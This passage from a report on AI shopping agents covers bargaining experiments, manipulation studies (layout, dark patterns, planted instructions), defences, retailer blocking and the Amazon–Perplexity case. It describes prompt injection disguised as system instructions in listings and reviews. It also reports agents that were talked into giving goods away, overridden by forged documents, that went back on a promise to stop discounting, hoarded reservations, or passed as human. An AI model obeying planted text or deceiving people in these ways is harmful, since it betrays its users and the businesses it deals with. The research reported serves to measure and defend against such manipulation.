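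A shopper facing a dealer could be at a greater disadvantage than the less fluent participants were. Everyone in the experiment had the same chance to rehearse and wrote instructions for both sides. A shopper usually can't practise against the dealer's agent, while the dealer can keep revising its agent's instructions from one sale to the next.

### Colleagues instead of companies

The participants in these three experiments were individuals in roughly equal positions, and no company sold anything. In Anthropic's two markets, the participants all worked for Anthropic, which also makes the agents they used. This is a greater limitation than the small samples when applying the results to a consumer's dealings with a business.

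The sellers in *Project Deal* were mostly getting rid of things they no longer wanted, and at least one cared about seeming nice. A shop has costs to cover and would not lower its prices to keep an office friendly. When Rowan's agent advertised for a bicycle to buy, it said it could spend up to $100. Everyone had the same budget, so this revealed little, but the seller's agent asked for only $75. The sellers in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, exploited such disclosures.

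The better model was also assigned at random, so buyers got it as often as sellers did. When one employee lost a few dollars because of Haiku, another employee gained them. A large retailer could choose a strong model for all of its sales, and it would then gain what shoppers lost. Buyers with weaker agents would probably still pay more, but the size of the difference may change, because a shop with fixed prices leaves little to haggle over, while a car dealer with a well-trained agent might take much more than 12%.

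The experiments didn't include some of the most common disputes with businesses, such as those over returning a faulty product, cancelling a subscription or claiming a refund. So they don't show how well an agent would do when its user has already paid and cannot go elsewhere. Each market was also open to every participant's agent, and Anthropic says it did not make *Project Deal* especially competitive or adversarial.

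These experiments add to the simulations mostly on the consumer's side. They show that an agent can find and complete many worthwhile deals after a short conversation with its user, and that knowing too little about the user can do more harm than trading badly. Simulations that used invented buyers with fixed lists of preferences could not have revealed this problem. It would presumably be at least as serious in a shop, where the shop's agent has no reason to ask whether the customer already owns a snowboard.

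In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, dealing with people rather than their agents. It lost money over time, partly because employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A company's agent can therefore be the one that bargains badly. But these customers were colleagues having fun with an early version of the shopkeeper, and ordinary software that blocked sales below cost would have prevented those losses. Even with that check, a customer's agent could still haggle over the shop's margin.

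## Tests of manipulation aimed at consumer agents

A seller can profit from a consumer agent without haggling. Many shops have fixed prices, so their profit from an agent depends on which product it picks, which extras end up in the basket, and whether it looks at rivals. Sellers can influence these outcomes in three ways.

Companies can arrange true information to suit themselves. A shop might list its most profitable kettle first and an equally good, cheaper one on page three. They can also use dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices against their own interest, such as a travel site that ticks the insurance box in advance. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a shop adds a service to the basket and hopes the customer pays for it without noticing. Finally, companies can plant instructions for agents, which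 security researchers call prompt injection. A restaurant could use a line in its online description to tell any agent reading it to book there, regardless of what the agent's user wants.

Flattering layouts and dark patterns are much older than AI agents, so an agent will meet them even on sites that weren't designed to target agents. Planting instructions only makes sense if an agent will read them. The categories overlap a little. For example, a fee that appears only at checkout is both true information shown late and a well-known dark pattern.

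### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues (2025) measured how a shop's layout affects an agent's choice. The Columbia-led team built a mock shop page showing eight products in two rows of four. The trials covered eight kinds of goods, from toothpaste to washing machines, using products from Amazon. In each trial, the agent saw a screenshot of the page and bought one item. Between trials, the software shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and gave some of them badges at random. The badges were therefore unrelated to quality, so any consistent effect on sales came from the badges alone.

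From almost 4,000 choices by each model, the team estimated how much each feature mattered, using what economists call a conditional logit model. It gives every product a score, and the chance that the agent picks a product is proportional to e raised to that score. If a change adds β to the score of a product that the agent picks with probability p, the new probability is

p × e^β / (1 − p + p × e^β)

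For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge, which the shop awards, adds 1.06 to a product's score. This raises a 10% chance of being chosen to 24.3%. The table shows how four changes affect a product that starts at 10%. The price row is calculated from the published estimates, and the other figures are the researchers' own.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
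|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The badge was worth far more than a 10% discount. The team estimated that a seller with the badge could charge 65% to 138% more, depending on the model, without losing sales. A shop that awards such badges could use them to promote the products it earns most on. Low-stock labels had little effect or a slightly negative one.

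The agents' small penalty for sponsored products gives users little protection, because advertisers pay mainly for a better position, and position strongly affected what the agents chose. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first had about the same effect as halving its price. The effect was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best position also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was at the bottom right and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. Placing it in the top left corner produced only about half of that increase. A shop that can tell which model is visiting could put the product it most wants to sell where that model is most likely to pick it.

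Agents still favoured certain positions and the shop's badge when they read the same information as a plain text list, so these preferences did not come from the pictures. A shop that gives agents a data feed instead of a web page would therefore keep much of its influence.

The agents knew almost nothing about what their user wanted, which probably gave badges and positions more influence than they would have over a detailed request. The team didn't test people, who are also known to favour top results and endorsed products. The models were better at tasks with a clear answer. When all eight products were identical except that one cost 5% less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one in 36.8% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 1.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none.

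All three models in the table are from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning. A later poster by Besbes and colleagues covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro and describes the same general pattern: the effect of a product's position varies by model, sponsorship makes a product less likely to be chosen, and the shop's endorsement makes it much more likely to be chosen.

### A listing written for the agent

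A seller on someone else's platform can change its product's description but not its position on the page. To test the effect of a new description, Besbes and colleagues chose one of the eight products in each category and gave a seller's agent a screenshot of the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share. The agent had to rewrite the description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features or stuffing in irrelevant keywords. They then reran the same 200 shuffled pages with the new text.

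The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But in three quarters of the combinations of product and model, the new text made no significant difference. In the rest, the gains ranged from 9 to 23.6 points, and the largest was for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer.

It isn't clear that buyers were worse off, since the descriptions were supposed to stay truthful and no single mousepad is right for everyone. Rival sellers would also rewrite their listings, which might cancel out some of the gain. But this was only one attempt by one agent, and a firm could test hundreds of versions against the most popular consumer agents and keep the ones that work, much as the dealer chain in the earlier example could learn which final price an agent accepts.

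### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built, in which both customers and businesses had agents. It had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, wrote to businesses, received offers from their agents and paid for one. A purchase was worth nothing unless it met every requirement. If it did, the customer gained twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid.

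When the directory returned the three best matches, customers using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest gains possible. They did worse when their agents had to write their own search queries and page through the results. Customers' total gains also fell when the directory returned 100 results instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

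In a test with three businesses, the agents also accepted the first offer to arrive in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. The order of the search results affected the strongest models much less, so their choice depended mainly on how fast a business replied.

The three businesses in the search-order test were identical. If the same was true here, customers lost nothing by taking the first offer. With real sellers they could lose a lot, because the speed of a reply is a poor guide to price. A corporate agent can answer in seconds, so a business could win customers by replying quickly with a mediocre offer. Effortless search is also less likely to make sellers compete if agents accept the first offer they receive, because they never see a cheaper rival's.

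### Shops with favourites

The most recent of these tests suggests that newer models still stop looking too soon. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine mock marketplaces for things like groceries, lodging and second-hand trainers. Each request had exactly one best answer among about 70 products, such as the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements, and the agent had to find and buy it.

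Every marketplace came in two versions with the same products and prices. One was neutral, and the other promoted randomly chosen products, but never the best one, using eight common techniques such as paid placement, biased search rankings, fees disclosed late, preselected extras and popularity cues. The versions differed only in the order, prominence and timing of information. Nothing on the pages was false, and an agent could find every relevant fact before buying.

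Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of trials on the neutral sites and 17.3% on the steered ones. The strongest model in that comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Fara1.5-27B, a smaller model built to operate computers, fell from 81.7% to 3.3% in the general shop.

The test counts buying the second-best of 70 products as a failure, just like buying the worst, so the drop in success rate doesn't measure how much money users would lose. It also uses all eight techniques together, which is harsher than many real shops. Most of the techniques had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol when used alone. In the general shop, its success rate fell from 100% to 63.3% with paid placement, 75.0% with biased rankings and 83.3% with late fees, and none of the other five lowered it by more than 10 points.

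Li and colleagues then looked for the habits behind the failures. In one experiment, they moved a single inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the page. Before the move, agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 trials but never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Prominence therefore affected how the agents treated the product once they had seen it, as well as whether they noticed it.

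In a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort found the best product in 90% of neutral trials but in none of the 50 steered trials, where it always stopped at the first page and bought something that met the basic requirements. Many people would also stop at the first page, and Li and colleagues did not compare the agents with human shoppers. But a person who sends an agent to search that many products presumably expects it to look further than they would themselves.

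The agents also assumed priorities that the user hadn't stated. Some requests asked for a laptop that was both light and long-lasting, with no indication that either mattered more. The agents bought whichever of the laptops they had inspected was best on the quality mentioned first in 45 of 50 trials with one word order and 41 of 50 with the other. A shop can't change the user's request, but agents that take their priorities from word order may well take them from a shop's banner too.

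Disclosing a price late exploited a third habit, deciding before checking all the facts. Search results showed the price of a product's basic version, while the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's own page. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 trials, and every time it was the product whose relevant price was missing from the search results.

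### Traps built for people

Dark patterns add deception to this kind of steering. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 700 tasks, each with one dark pattern as a trap. They generated 600 of the websites and archived the other 100 from real sites. A typical task was to buy a bouquet for under $30 on a site where premium shipping was already selected. The agent could always avoid the trap and still finish the task. When the traps were removed from the generated sites, the agents succeeded almost every time, so the tasks themselves were not too hard.

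For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites, including Amazon, Starbucks and Southwest Airlines. They created 313 tasks that involved encountering these patterns. Twenty-nine people also did some of the tasks, and only four suspected that the researchers had added the patterns.

The table shows how often the traps worked. The figures for the live sites are 100% minus Guo and colleagues' avoidance rates. The two studies also used different software to let each model operate a browser.

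| | Generated sites | Live sites |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 36.3% |

In both studies, the traps worked on people about a third of the time. They worked on the same models twice as often as on people in one study and about as often in the other. Artificial websites can't fully explain this difference, because traps from real sites also worked on Cuvin and colleagues' agents 55% to 71% of the time.

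A likelier reason for the difference is what the traps pushed agents to do. Fake signs of popularity worked about 90% of the time on the plainest agents in *DECEPTICON* but only about 7% of the time in *SusBench*. In one *DECEPTICON* task, the user asks for "the best Air Fryer" without saying what makes one best, so an agent could reasonably treat a sales message as a clue. In one *SusBench* example, the popularity message promotes a free trial the user never asked for, which an agent can easily turn down. If this explanation is right, vague instructions make an agent easier to manipulate, and shoppers who ask for a "good" product are more exposed than those who name a model. The researchers did not test this directly.

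People and agents tended to miss the same things on the live sites. They avoided guilt-inducing buttons and misleadingly prominent ones at least 80% of the time, but avoided confusing wording only 45% of the time, preselected options 29% and hidden information 11%. The last figure may exaggerate the harm, since an agent failed whenever it didn't click to reveal an extra fee, even if knowing the fee would not have changed the purchase.

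How often an agent is fooled also depends on what it can see. Agents that read a page's code as well as its image nearly always closed pop-up advertisements, while those that saw only the image fell for about a third of them. The image-only agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. In some cases, the other agents' software had cut the small word "Advertisement" out of the button's image.

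For someone trying to leave a service, the most worrying result concerns obstruction, which means making a task needlessly difficult because the company doesn't want it done. Obstruction worked on Cuvin and colleagues' most basic agents 97% of the time and on people 44% of the time. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) notes that Cuvin and colleagues' categories of manipulation include making services easy to join and hard to cancel. A customer might send an agent to cancel a subscription because the process is tedious, and a company could make it tedious in a way that defeats the agent more often than the customer.

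### Whether better models resist

Cuvin and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. Across four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the traps worked 38.5% of the time on the smallest and 73.7% on the largest. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason raised the traps' success rate from 37.6% to 71.2%, though more reasoning made no difference to OpenAI's o3. In the air fryer task, Gemini with little room to reason dismissed an urgent pop-up as ordinary marketing. With more room, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible sign of quality and bought the product.

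This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, while the largest completed 38.6%. In at least half of its attempts, the smallest model neither triggered the trap nor finished the task, and an agent that fails before reaching the checkout can't fall for a trap there. The smallest model triggered 3.3 traps for every task it completed and the largest 1.9, so the larger model was safer by that measure. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ratio rose slightly with extra reasoning, from 2.3 to 2.6, so the reasoning may have done some harm.

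Li and colleagues found the opposite trend a year later. On the steered version of their general shop, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 essentially never bought the best product. With little reasoning, GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol bought it in 90.0%. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so the best current agents may do better.

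The two results can both be true. Li and colleagues' shops contained no false facts, so an agent that thought longer could work out which product was best. Some of Cuvin and colleagues' sites contained fabricated claims, and an agent that takes such claims seriously may be misled further the more it thinks. The models also differ by a generation. None of these studies tested GPT-5.6 on the older traps, so the 70% success rates from 2025 may not apply to today's best agents.

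Cheaper models have not improved as much. With little reasoning, the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, bought the best product in 11.7% and 0% of the steered trials, compared with 51.7% for Sol. In the bargaining simulations, a buyer with a weaker agent usually paid somewhat more for the same product, but here the buyer would probably get a different product and might never find out that the site had a better one.

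### Planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues used their simulated market to compare planted instructions with ordinary dishonest advertising. One business at a time changed its description in one of five ways. In three of them, it claimed awards it had never won, invented happy customers, or frightened readers about its competitors. In the other two, it included text disguised as a system instruction to choose it, and the stronger version also claimed there was an emergency at rival businesses. An honest description served as the control.

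Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although the stronger planted instructions had some effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and invented customers also worked on the two small models.

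An agent that resists planted instructions can still show poor judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood every attack, yet in some of the first-offer tests it accepted the first offer every time. Planting an instruction would not help a seller facing such an agent, but responding quickly enough to make the first offer would help quite a lot. Responding quickly is also legal, so an established business is more likely to use that tactic.

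The tests used crude attacks that any human reader would spot. A determined seller could hide the text better or tailor it to a particular model, and the results don't show how well the stronger models would resist that. The attacker also doesn't have to control the listing. *SovereignPA-Bench* cites work documenting planted instructions in shopping reviews, which almost anyone can write. An honest shop could then pass a rival's instructions to every agent that reads its reviews, and a consumer agent has to read reviews to do its job.

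### What the defences achieved

Warning the agent is the easiest defence, but it helps only a little. When Besbes and colleagues told agents to ignore a product's position, it still affected the agents' choices almost as much as before. Telling them to put price first worked better. It made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's badge, though some position bias remained. A shopper who cares mainly about price should therefore tell the agent.

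Cuvin and colleagues warned their agents about dark patterns by giving them definitions and examples and telling them to avoid these designs. This warning reduced the patterns' effectiveness by an average of 12%. Some agents recognised a dark pattern but went along with it after reasoning that the task required it. Adding a second model that inspected each page and pointed out suspicious elements reduced effectiveness by an average of 28.6%. The agents completed 23.4% of tasks without any defence, 42.6% with the warning and 58.3% with the second model. The second model helped most against false urgency and fake popularity, but it worked less well than the warning did on misleading wording and visual tricks.

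Li and colleagues got much larger improvements by changing how the agent works. Their software has the model list the user's requirements and any priorities the user stated before it starts browsing, and then keeps that list fixed. It also gives the model a checking tool to use before it buys. The model has to show from what it has seen that it has searched enough and that no missing fact could change the choice. They compared this with a prompt that gave the same advice.

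| Best product bought on steered sites | No defence | Advice in the prompt | List and checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, general shop | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2,112 products | 0.0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

Agents worked almost as long with the prompt as with the new software, so extra effort alone doesn't explain the difference. Most of the gain in the large shop came from the checking tool, which reached 66.7% without the list, compared with 6.7% for the list without the tool. Li and colleagues designed the tool around failures they had seen in these same shops, so the results somewhat favor it. In a small test on a lodging site, results still improved from 16.7% to 50.0%.

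This defence made Terra's purchases take 2.6 times as long. The delay matters little to someone buying a washing machine, but a supplier that charges a flat monthly fee for its agent would have to pay for the extra computing, and its customers would rarely see the benefit. The defence also needs a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that some people might run on their own computer for privacy, bought the best product in 4.2% of trials with the same software. After Li and colleagues trained it on examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, it did so in 22.9%.

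None of these experiments measured a defence against planted instructions. Bansal and colleagues compared models, so the practical lesson is to avoid the weak ones. Controls outside the model, such as AP2's signed spending limits, can cap the loss, but they would not stop an agent from booking the wrong restaurant at a normal price.

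## What businesses allow consumer agents to do

A shop can refuse to deal with a consumer agent instead of trying to outbargain it. Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (November 2026) reported that some online shops accept consumer agents while others, including Amazon, block them. The shops that accept agents mostly let them buy but not negotiate.

### Fixed prices and open ones

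Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, is a typical buyer. It pays with cards its user has saved in Link, a service of the payments company Stripe, as Dina (2026) notes in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*. Dina also describes an arrangement with Visa that lets agents in ChatGPT buy from about 175 million merchants, though probably far fewer have sold anything to an agent.

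When the price is fixed, an agent's skill at haggling doesn't help the buyer. If a jacket costs $90 and the buyer would pay up to $120, the buyer gains $30 whichever model their agent runs on. A better agent can still help by finding the same jacket for $80 at another shop, but only if that shop lets the agent browse.

Agents haggle where the price is negotiable or the customer has a complaint. Cars are the best-known case, but most of the evidence comes from people with a commercial interest. CarEdge supplied the count of its negotiations and the examples of its discounts, and one dealer guessed how often two agents close a sale. Agents also negotiate bills. In 2022 DoNotPay, an American company that sells automated help with consumer disputes, publicised a chat in which its software got $120 a year off an employee's Comcast internet bill. Companies choose such examples because they went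 well, so they show that an agent can win a discount but not how often it does.

Refunds, cancellations and complaints usually go through customer service. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* mentions a demonstration in which a consumer agent tracked packages and chatted with FedEx's staff without its user's help. Winning a disputed refund would be harder. Only the company that took the money can refund it, so it matters a great deal whether that company will talk to the customer's agent.

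### What a refusal is worth

When a shop refuses a consumer's agent, both sides may lose a sale, and the side that needs the sale less is in the stronger position. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), about 61 million Americans start their shopping research with AI, but 59.7% of the most recent purchases made with AI's help went through Amazon's own website. If shoppers take an AI's advice and then visit Amazon anyway, Amazon loses little by refusing their agents, while a small shop that few people would find on their own could lose a lot.

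When a business refuses AI agents, shoppers who use them lose an outside option. Suppose an agent finds a kettle for $60 but can't see that Amazon sells it for $52. The user either pays $8 more or checks Amazon by hand, which is the chore they wanted to avoid. Other shops also have less reason to cut prices if they know agents can't make the comparison.

Another reason Amazon may prefer people to visit its site themselves is that they see its advertisements and recommendations. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) says Perplexity, the AI company that Amazon sued over its shopping agent, claims that Amazon wants to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon's stated reasons are security, privacy and the quality of the shopping experience.

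### Amazon against Perplexity

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's computer. If the user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to move around the site.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products into its store. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) wrote that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to identify Comet's agent, and that the unauthorised activity dated back to at least November 2024. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal an active agent, which Amazon could then easily have blocked.

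Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence of this, though she had earlier indicated that the question was close. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, suspended the order while it considered the case.

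On 4 August a three-judge panel cancelled the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the shopper was the one who accessed Amazon, because the federal law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and the Assistant is only a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and returned instructions, but did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Judge Smith also warned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

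Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, and that Amazon would lose customers' goodwill as a result. The panel considered the evidence for this weak. Tests in simulated shops give the worry some support, because agents from 2025 often bought the wrong product. But a shopper who picks an agent has presumably accepted some risk of mistakes, and the panel wrote that an injunction would impair consumer choice.

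Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the ruling in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar this traffic. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove "access" on the facts before it, and left open what would happen if Perplexity had more control over the Assistant. An agent that logs in from its supplier's servers might therefore get less protection than a browser on the shopper's own computer. The panel added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

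Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. The panel had relied on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's, so proof of contact could revive the hacking claims. By late September the case was back in the lower court, which had not yet decided whether Perplexity broke any law or contract.

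### The block on Muse

Amazon acted against Meta without waiting for that decision. On the evening of 20 September, Muse users who sent their agent to Amazon began to see a pop-up stating that access by an unauthorised agent broke Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Bishop (2026) broke the story in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, and reported that Amazon had already asked Meta to remove its store from Muse and that Meta had declined.

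The message relied on the shopper's contract with Amazon, not on any agreement with Meta. Amazon could presumably enforce that contract against the shopper, for example by suspending their account. A consumer who depends on Amazon for deliveries would lose much more from that than Meta would.

According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and collects data from their accounts. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Meta had already written in its launch announcement that passwords go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them. The complaint about personalisation is weaker from the shopper's point of view. Some people will miss Amazon's recommendations, but others use an agent because they want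 to see products that Amazon did not select for them.

An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison treats the agent as a middleman, and businesses commonly choose which middlemen they work with. The appeals court treated Comet's agent as the shopper's own tool, much more like a browser. Muse is harder to classify because it acts on one person's instructions but keeps that person's login details in its supplier's system.

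Amazon also has its own agent, an experimental feature called Buy for Me that completes purchases on other retailers' sites. Some retailers told The Information that they believed Amazon was using bots to copy their listings, sometimes with out-of-date details. Amazon replied that retailers can opt out at any time. That is consistent with its request that Meta let it opt out, but a small retailer first has to notice that it has been included.

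Shops can also have good reasons to restrict agents. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) describes a test by the technology site The Verge on The RealReal, which sells second-hand luxury goods and reserves an item for 20 minutes while a customer decides. Meta's agent, Muse, renewed its reservations on ten one-of-a-kind items for hours without buying any. Its user could put off the decision without paying, while nobody else could buy the items. A limit on renewals would solve that problem without banning agents.

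Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* reports that eBay, like Amazon, has moved to stop independent agents from completing purchases. A headline in TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) announces plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well. But Amazon's refusal may not be permanent. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reports that Amazon has signalled openness to working with outside agents later and has advertised a job in "agentic commerce". A temporary block could help Amazon get better terms from the companies that supply these agents.

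### Retailers that let agents in

Shopify, which supplies the software behind many independent online shops, welcomed Muse in the same week that Amazon banned it, according to *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026). This fits the two companies' interests. Shopify does better when its merchants sell more, wherever the customer comes from, while Amazon also benefits when customers browse its own site.

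Other retailers allow agents up to a point. The October report by PYMNTS describes three arrangements. QVC, the television shopping company, lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. Walmart lets people choose its products inside Google's Gemini, and then its own shopping assistant, Sparky, takes over the basket. Sparky is therefore the agent present when Walmart can sell the shopper extras.

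Shops turn away some agents by mistake. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, explains that security systems may take them for scrapers, programs that copy a site's contents in bulk. An agent that fails to buy something may then report only that the site didn't work, and its user won't know whether the shop has a policy against agents or a badly adjusted filter.

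### How the Personal Agent Protocol divides control

On 6 October 2026 Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents for businesses, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, a common standard for dealings between consumer agents and companies. The partners include Walmart, Shopify and Stripe, but not Amazon. The first draft, version 0.1, was due later that month. According to the protocol's website, companies currently either block an agent or let it sign in as the user and do anything the user can. The protocol adds settings in between. For example, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval for a booking.

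The website's main example is a customer who wants to return a jacket. The customer's agent first looks for a file called poppy.json at a standard address on the shop's site. The file identifies the shop and lists its sign-in service, its interfaces for software and its own agent, if it has one. The agent also checks that the sign-in service lists the shop's web address, which should make it harder for an impostor to collect logins. This step is called discovery, and it means the agent doesn't have to guess its way around the site or disguise itself. But the company decides whether to publish the file and which agents to admit, so the customer can rely on this route only if the company allows it.

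The customer then signs in on the shop's own page through OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program access an account without having the password. This would meet Amazon's objection to agents that store login details, although a company can also accept a password from the agent.

In return, the company learns more about the customer. One session covers everything the agent does, including, as Dina notes, questions it asked as a guest before the customer signed in. If an agent asks a phone company what it costs to cancel a contract, then signs in and requests a discount, the company can connect the two requests. This helps the customer if it makes a threat to leave more believable, but it hurts them if the agent has just learned that leaving would cost $300.

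During sign-in, the customer chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both. Either side can withdraw the permission later. The company limits what the customer can permit, and those limits can favor the company. For example, a phone company could let agents upgrade a plan but make customers call to cancel one. The protocol's overview has no rule against this.

The company also chooses where the agent works, and this choice probably affects bargaining the most. On the ordinary website, the agent can see roughly what a person would see, including any dark patterns. Through a software interface, it gets the data without the layout, though the company still chooses what to include and in what order. If the company sends it to a corporate agent, as the jacket shop does for returns, it learns only what that agent reveals. A company could build that conversation around a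 single final offer, the format in which simulated sellers took nearly the whole surplus.

In these conversations, both sides have to state whether a person or an AI is speaking. This rule would require CarEdge's agent, which passed for a human buyer at the Subaru dealership, to disclose that it is an AI. Disclosure makes it easier for companies to accept agents without fear of deception, but also to treat agents differently from people.

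The protocol leaves payments to later extensions, and AP2's signed authorisations could also cover that step. Visa runs a rival standard, the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Stripe and Shopify have also joined. The overview has no rules for making a binding offer and no guarantee that an agent will get the same price as a person.

### Shopkeepers that gave the goods away

A company that lets its agent negotiate also risks losing money. In Project Vend, Anthropic's shopkeeper agent sold tungsten cubes at a loss, gave some items away, and handed out discount codes when employees asked for them. It offered a discount to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it announced that it would stop, but it resumed within days.

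Later in 2025 a newer version ran a vending machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, and Joanna Stern described the results in the paper. One reporter spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it made everything free for a while. It also gave away a PlayStation 5 that the staff had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes". Anthropic then added a second agent to act as its chief executive and enforce discipline. The journalists forged board documents that suspended the second agent's authority, and everything became free again. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

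The journalists spent far more time and imagination than people normally would on a bag of crisps. A consumer agent could easily be as persistent, but its supplier would presumably not let it forge documents. The shopkeepers were also allowed to set a price of zero, and few retailers would give an agent that authority.

Walmart has used a much more limited kind of corporate agent to bargain with its suppliers. It has too many suppliers for its buyers to negotiate properly with all of them, and some suppliers had just signed standard terms. Walmart therefore tried a chatbot from Pactum, which sells automated negotiation. Van Hoek and colleagues, some of whom worked for Walmart, report in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of 89 suppliers in an average of 11 days. It saved Walmart 1.5% on average and obtained more time to pay.

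A 1.5% saving on a $100,000 contract is only $1,500, but the chatbot could negotiate with thousands of suppliers at little extra cost. It negotiated only a few terms, within limits Walmart had set, so no supplier could have talked it into a very bad deal. People negotiated for the suppliers, and a small supplier may have felt unable to refuse such a large customer, much like a consumer facing a dominant company, although consumers rarely negotiate $100,000 contracts. The published results don't include the suppliers' own limits, so we can't tell from them how much of the surplus Walmart took.

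### The price a person would have got

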